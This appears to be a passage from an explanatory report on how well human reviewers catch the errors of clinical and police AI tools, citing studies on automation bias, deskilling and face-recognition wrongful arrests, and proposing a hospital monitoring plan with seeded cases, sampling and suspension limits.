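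In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms from 60 cases alone. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. The software missed the cancer in 14 cases. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the software. Eye-tracking showed that their eyes also stopped on those images slightly less often with the software.

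In another 14 cases, the software had marked something suspicious in a healthy woman. Readers did better on these with the software, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. As with explanations, checking something the software points to is easier than finding something it has missed. In the invented programme of 10,000 people, the opaque model misses 8. Readers would find 5.7 of those 8 at the unaided rate and 3.1 at the aided rate.

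The size of the drop may differ in practice, since missed cancers are far rarer in ordinary screening and every reader in the study worked alone first. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work as a pilot study. The researchers want suppliers to choose thresholds that reduce missed cancers without adding marks, which is hard because a lower threshold normally adds them. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

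The sign of this failure is that reviewers start to reject a smaller share of the model's wrong outputs. They may also agree with the model more often overall, which managers could easily mistake for well-earned trust.

### Less effort with a better model

Reviewers may also try less hard when they know the model is good. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate model than with a 75% accurate one. Each recruiter judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international skills survey, so he knew each candidate's actual ability. He randomly assigned recruiters to no AI, one of those two models or a perfect one, and told them how accurate their model was. The first 12 applications were for practice, and accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

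Recruiters with the 75% model spent longer on each application than those with the 85% model, but there is only limited evidence that they also made better decisions. The difference in decision quality was statistically significant on a ten-point score that also counted how confident the recruiters were, but not on the decision about whether to interview someone.

Both groups of recruiters with AI did better on average than recruiters without it. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a popular book that claims recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those without AI, but Dell'Acqua's results contradict this. A hospital therefore shouldn't buy a worse model to keep its staff attentive.

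Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show mathematically that reviewers may check less without being biased at all. In a simplified version of their model, a reviewer checks an output if

$$\text{share of outputs that are wrong} \times \text{chance of finding the error} \times \text{benefit of correcting it} > \text{cost of checking}$$

Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds half of all errors, and the reviewer values correcting an error as much as an hour of their time. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if more than about 6.7% of outputs are wrong. If correcting an error matters ten times as much to the hospital and its patients, the hospital wants the checks to continue until the error rate falls below about 0.67%. If the model is wrong 3% of the time, a sensible reviewer would stop checking even though the hospital still needs the checks.

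Reviewers can stop checking suddenly. Huang and colleagues find that a tiny difference in how well people spot errors can decide whether they check at all. Warning staff about bias would not solve this. A hospital would do better to make checking quicker, or to give reviewers time for it and credit for the errors they find. A steady fall in the time spent on each case is the sign to watch for.

### Reviewers who ignore a better model

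In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with deceptive hotel reviews, people gained nothing from a much better model. When it disagreed with them, they mostly kept their own answers, even though they earned extra money for every right one. They were barely better than guessing, so doctors who know their field may behave differently. Buijsman cites research by He and colleagues that links such results to people overestimating their own performance.

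Buijsman also describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues. People told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people told that it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time. A hospital can therefore learn very little from the rate of agreement about whether its reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones. If reviewers are ignoring a better model, many of the outputs they reject will later prove right.

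### Whether unaided skills fade

Doctors who can no longer judge cases alone cannot check the model, or take over when it is offline. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centres that had introduced software to detect growths during colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results for 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before the software arrived, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the fall.

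*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, and then without it again.

| Colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth of 5 mm or more | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
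| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. But three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

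Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they performed the unaided colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using the software. But if a hospital's software failed for a day, its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones, and they might not have time to regain any lost skill.

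A hospital can watch for this by having doctors regularly work without the software and tracking what they find. It would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, so it can judge a whole department this way but not an individual doctor.

### A witness who confirmed the wrong man

In December 2020, two men beat up a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St Louis. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes the investigation. Detective Matthew Shute had a blurry video of one attacker, whose hood and surgical mask hid much of his face. He ran a still from it through face-recognition software, which searched more than 250,000 police photographs and returned several people who looked similar. Shute pursued one of them, Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent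 connection to the scene. In its policy, the city warned officers not to base any decision solely on such a result.

The police therefore needed something else, and in August 2021 they showed Feldman photographs of six men, including Gatlin. Feldman had a brain injury from the attack and told them he remembered very little. A police camera recorded the session. He narrowed the choice to two men, then put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile, pointed to the other man and said, "I want to say it's him."

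The detectives did not accept this straight away. Feldman picked up Gatlin's photograph again and said he wasn't sure. Another detective, Matthew Welle, asked him to think about the attacker's complexion, hair and clothes, and then to picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman chose Gatlin and looked up at Welle, who said "Okay!" and had him circle the photograph and sign it.

This was the only evidence when the police filed their complaint. Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Prosecutors and defence lawyers learned of the recording only months after the arrest, when an officer mentioned it under questioning. In February 2024 a judge watched it and immediately barred the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the following month. Gatlin has sued. According to ID Tech Wire's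 *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026), the defendants now include Amazon Web Services, which says its terms prohibit police from using the software in criminal investigations.

Officially, a witness had confirmed the software's match. But Feldman had almost no memory of the attacker, so he could add very little new evidence. Welle knew which photograph showed the suspect, and although the police had brought in a third officer to run the session impartially, the judge found that Welle interfered. Feldman's first answer was also disregarded, so the check could only confirm the match, even if the match was wrong.

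Even a properly run lineup would have been weak evidence, because the software had selected Gatlin for his resemblance to the man in the video. As an invented example, suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. Being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by 6, which raises a 20% probability to 60%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 50% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.2, which raises the probability from 20% to 23%. The civil-rights lawyer Philip Mayor calls this "a rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

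Mayor was talking about Detroit, where police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for stealing watches. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union helped to file for Williams, alleges that the woman who picked out his photograph had not been in the shop, had only watched the video that the police already had, and knew that their lead came from face recognition. If so, her check was a second look at the same images by someone who knew that the software had produced a suspect.

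Detroit settled the case in 2024. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, police there need independent and reliable evidence against someone before they put a face-recognition match in a lineup. The ACLU's summary of the settlement (2024) adds that witnesses must see one photograph at a time and say how confident they are. The city must also audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

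The audit matters because rules alone often fail. The Washington Post examined detailed records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. Hospitals should likewise record a reviewer's first answer and inspect a sample of cases to see what the reviewer did.

### The argument about the "clinician in the loop"

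*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) argues that human review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, a doctor examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless treatment. Overriding it is more work and a greater personal risk, because the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and may be liable if the tool was right. The paper concludes that busy doctors cannot reliably catch the errors of opaque models and should not be treated as a failsafe.

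Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, makes the best case for the other side in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, although his piece was not a reply to that article. He accepts Taib and colleagues' finding but notes that a week later the same journal published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. He thinks hospitals should evaluate the doctor and the model as a pair, and that doctors can learn to work well with a model. He says they should form their own reading before opening the model's output and write one line about every disagreement. After a year, he says, those lines would show where the model fails in that department.

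Pesapane is right that the result depends on the doctor and the model together. But much of his advice relies on self-discipline, and he says that people can't see automation bias in themselves. Toro-Tobon's criticism is fair to a hospital that relies on a doctor's signature, but it applies much less to one that measures whether its reviewers catch errors and stops using the model if they don't. Pesapane's record of disagreements can help measure this, but it omits every case in which the doctor and the model made the same mistake.

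### Finding the people the model missed

If only flagged people get a confirmatory test, the hospital learns about the model's false alarms but not its misses. In the invented programme, the opaque model clears 9,413 people, 8 of whom are sick. Suppose a new fault cuts the model's sensitivity from 92% to 70%, so that it misses 30. Even with a perfect confirmatory test, the hospital would see only that confirmed cases had fallen from 92 to 70. It would see almost exactly the same drop if the model were working normally and the number of sick people had fallen from 100 to 76.

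Testing a small random sample of the cleared people would find almost no misses. In a sample of 500, the hospital would find 0.4 misses on average, and none about 65% of the time. If it found none, there could still be up to about 56 misses among everyone cleared. Even with the fault, the sample would contain 1.6 misses on average, and none about 20% of the time.

People with scores just below the threshold are a better group to sample. Of the people in Tondo whom the last rise in the threshold would have excluded, 1.7% had tested positive. If 6 of the 8 missed people in the invented programme are among the 941 who came closest to being flagged, testing 500 of that group would find 3.2 misses on average, and would find none only about 1% of the time. But this sample would never include the other 2 missed people, and it would not reveal a fault that gives some sick people very low scores.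 The hospital should therefore also test a smaller random sample of everyone else below the threshold.

Disease registers can reveal missed diagnoses without extra tests. Imaging Technology News (2025) describes a study by Milch and colleagues that used a state cancer register to find breast cancers diagnosed within a year of screening. The radiologists' sensitivity was 88.6%. The AI's was 74.4% if only its elevated-risk cases counted as positive, and 94.0% if intermediate-risk cases counted too, although it would then have recalled 41.8% of women. Results from such a comparison arrive at least a year after screening. They also include some cancers that developed after the screen, and exclude slow-growing ones that nobody has found yet.

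A hospital can also add old scans with known diagnoses to the daily work. If it chooses scans on which the model missed the diagnosis, it can measure how often reviewers catch these misses, but not how often the model misses a diagnosis in new patients. Staff should know that some cases are tests but not which ones, and the records system must ensure that nobody contacts a patient about a test case.

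Seeding may also help reviewers stay alert. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Harvard professor Wolfe says that people miss more disease as it becomes rarer among the cases they read. A radiologist who read only the scans that the invented model cleared would see a sick person about once in 1,200 scans. Adding one seeded case for every 200 scans would raise the rate of scans showing disease to about one in 170.

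A cancer programme with a good register should use the register to estimate long-run sensitivity and the sample near the threshold as an earlier warning. For tuberculosis or sepsis, later diagnoses are harder to trace or come too late to interpret, so the hospital has to rely more on sampling.

### A monitoring plan

How often reviewers override the model doesn't show, by itself, whether they are correcting its errors. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 900 are right, and each overrides 100. If one overrides only wrong outputs and the other only right ones, the first ends with 1,000 correct decisions and the second with 800.

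| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs overridden | 45 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 55 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 91% | 82% |

The model alone would be right 90% of the time, so the second reviewer does a lot of harm. To tell these reviewers apart, the hospital has to find out whether the model or the reviewer was right. When a reviewer overrides a flag, the patient often gets no confirmatory test, so the hospital should test a random sample of those patients as well.

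The limits in this plan are examples. A real programme would have to set its own, based on how much harm a missed case causes and how many cases it handles.

| What to measure | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Override rates, separately for right and wrong outputs | Reviewers reject fewer wrong outputs, or more right ones | Review the cases with staff; suspend the model if final decisions are less accurate than before it arrived |
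| Seeded cases that the model got wrong | Reviewers find 17 or fewer of 34 in a quarter | Suspend the model |
| Time per case, separately for flagged and cleared cases | The median for cleared cases falls by a quarter | Add seeded cases to find out whether accuracy has fallen too |
| Confirmed cases and sampled misses, by age, sex, ward and scanner | One group's results get worse while the others stay the same | Stop using the model for that group until new tests explain why |
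| Results of work without the model | Doctors find less disease than they did before launch | Schedule more unaided work |

Taib and colleagues' figures show how the limit for seeded cases would work. Reviewers who catch 71% of the model's misses would find about 24 of the 34. If automation bias cut the rate to 39%, they would find about 13. Assuming the judgements are independent, suspending the check when reviewers find 17 or fewer would suspend a sound check less than 1% of the time and a failed one about 93% of the time. But every extra limit adds false alarms. A hospital that applied this one to four groups every quarter would have about a 12% chance of at least one needless suspension in a year.

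The hospital should write down the limits before launch and give the power to suspend the model to someone who doesn't depend on it to get through the day's work. It also needs people to take over if the model is suspended. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI support cut radiologists' reading by 44%. If a programme had reduced its staff to match, switching the software off would leave the remaining staff with about 79% more reading. The plan therefore has to name the people who would do that reading, and they need regular practice without the model.
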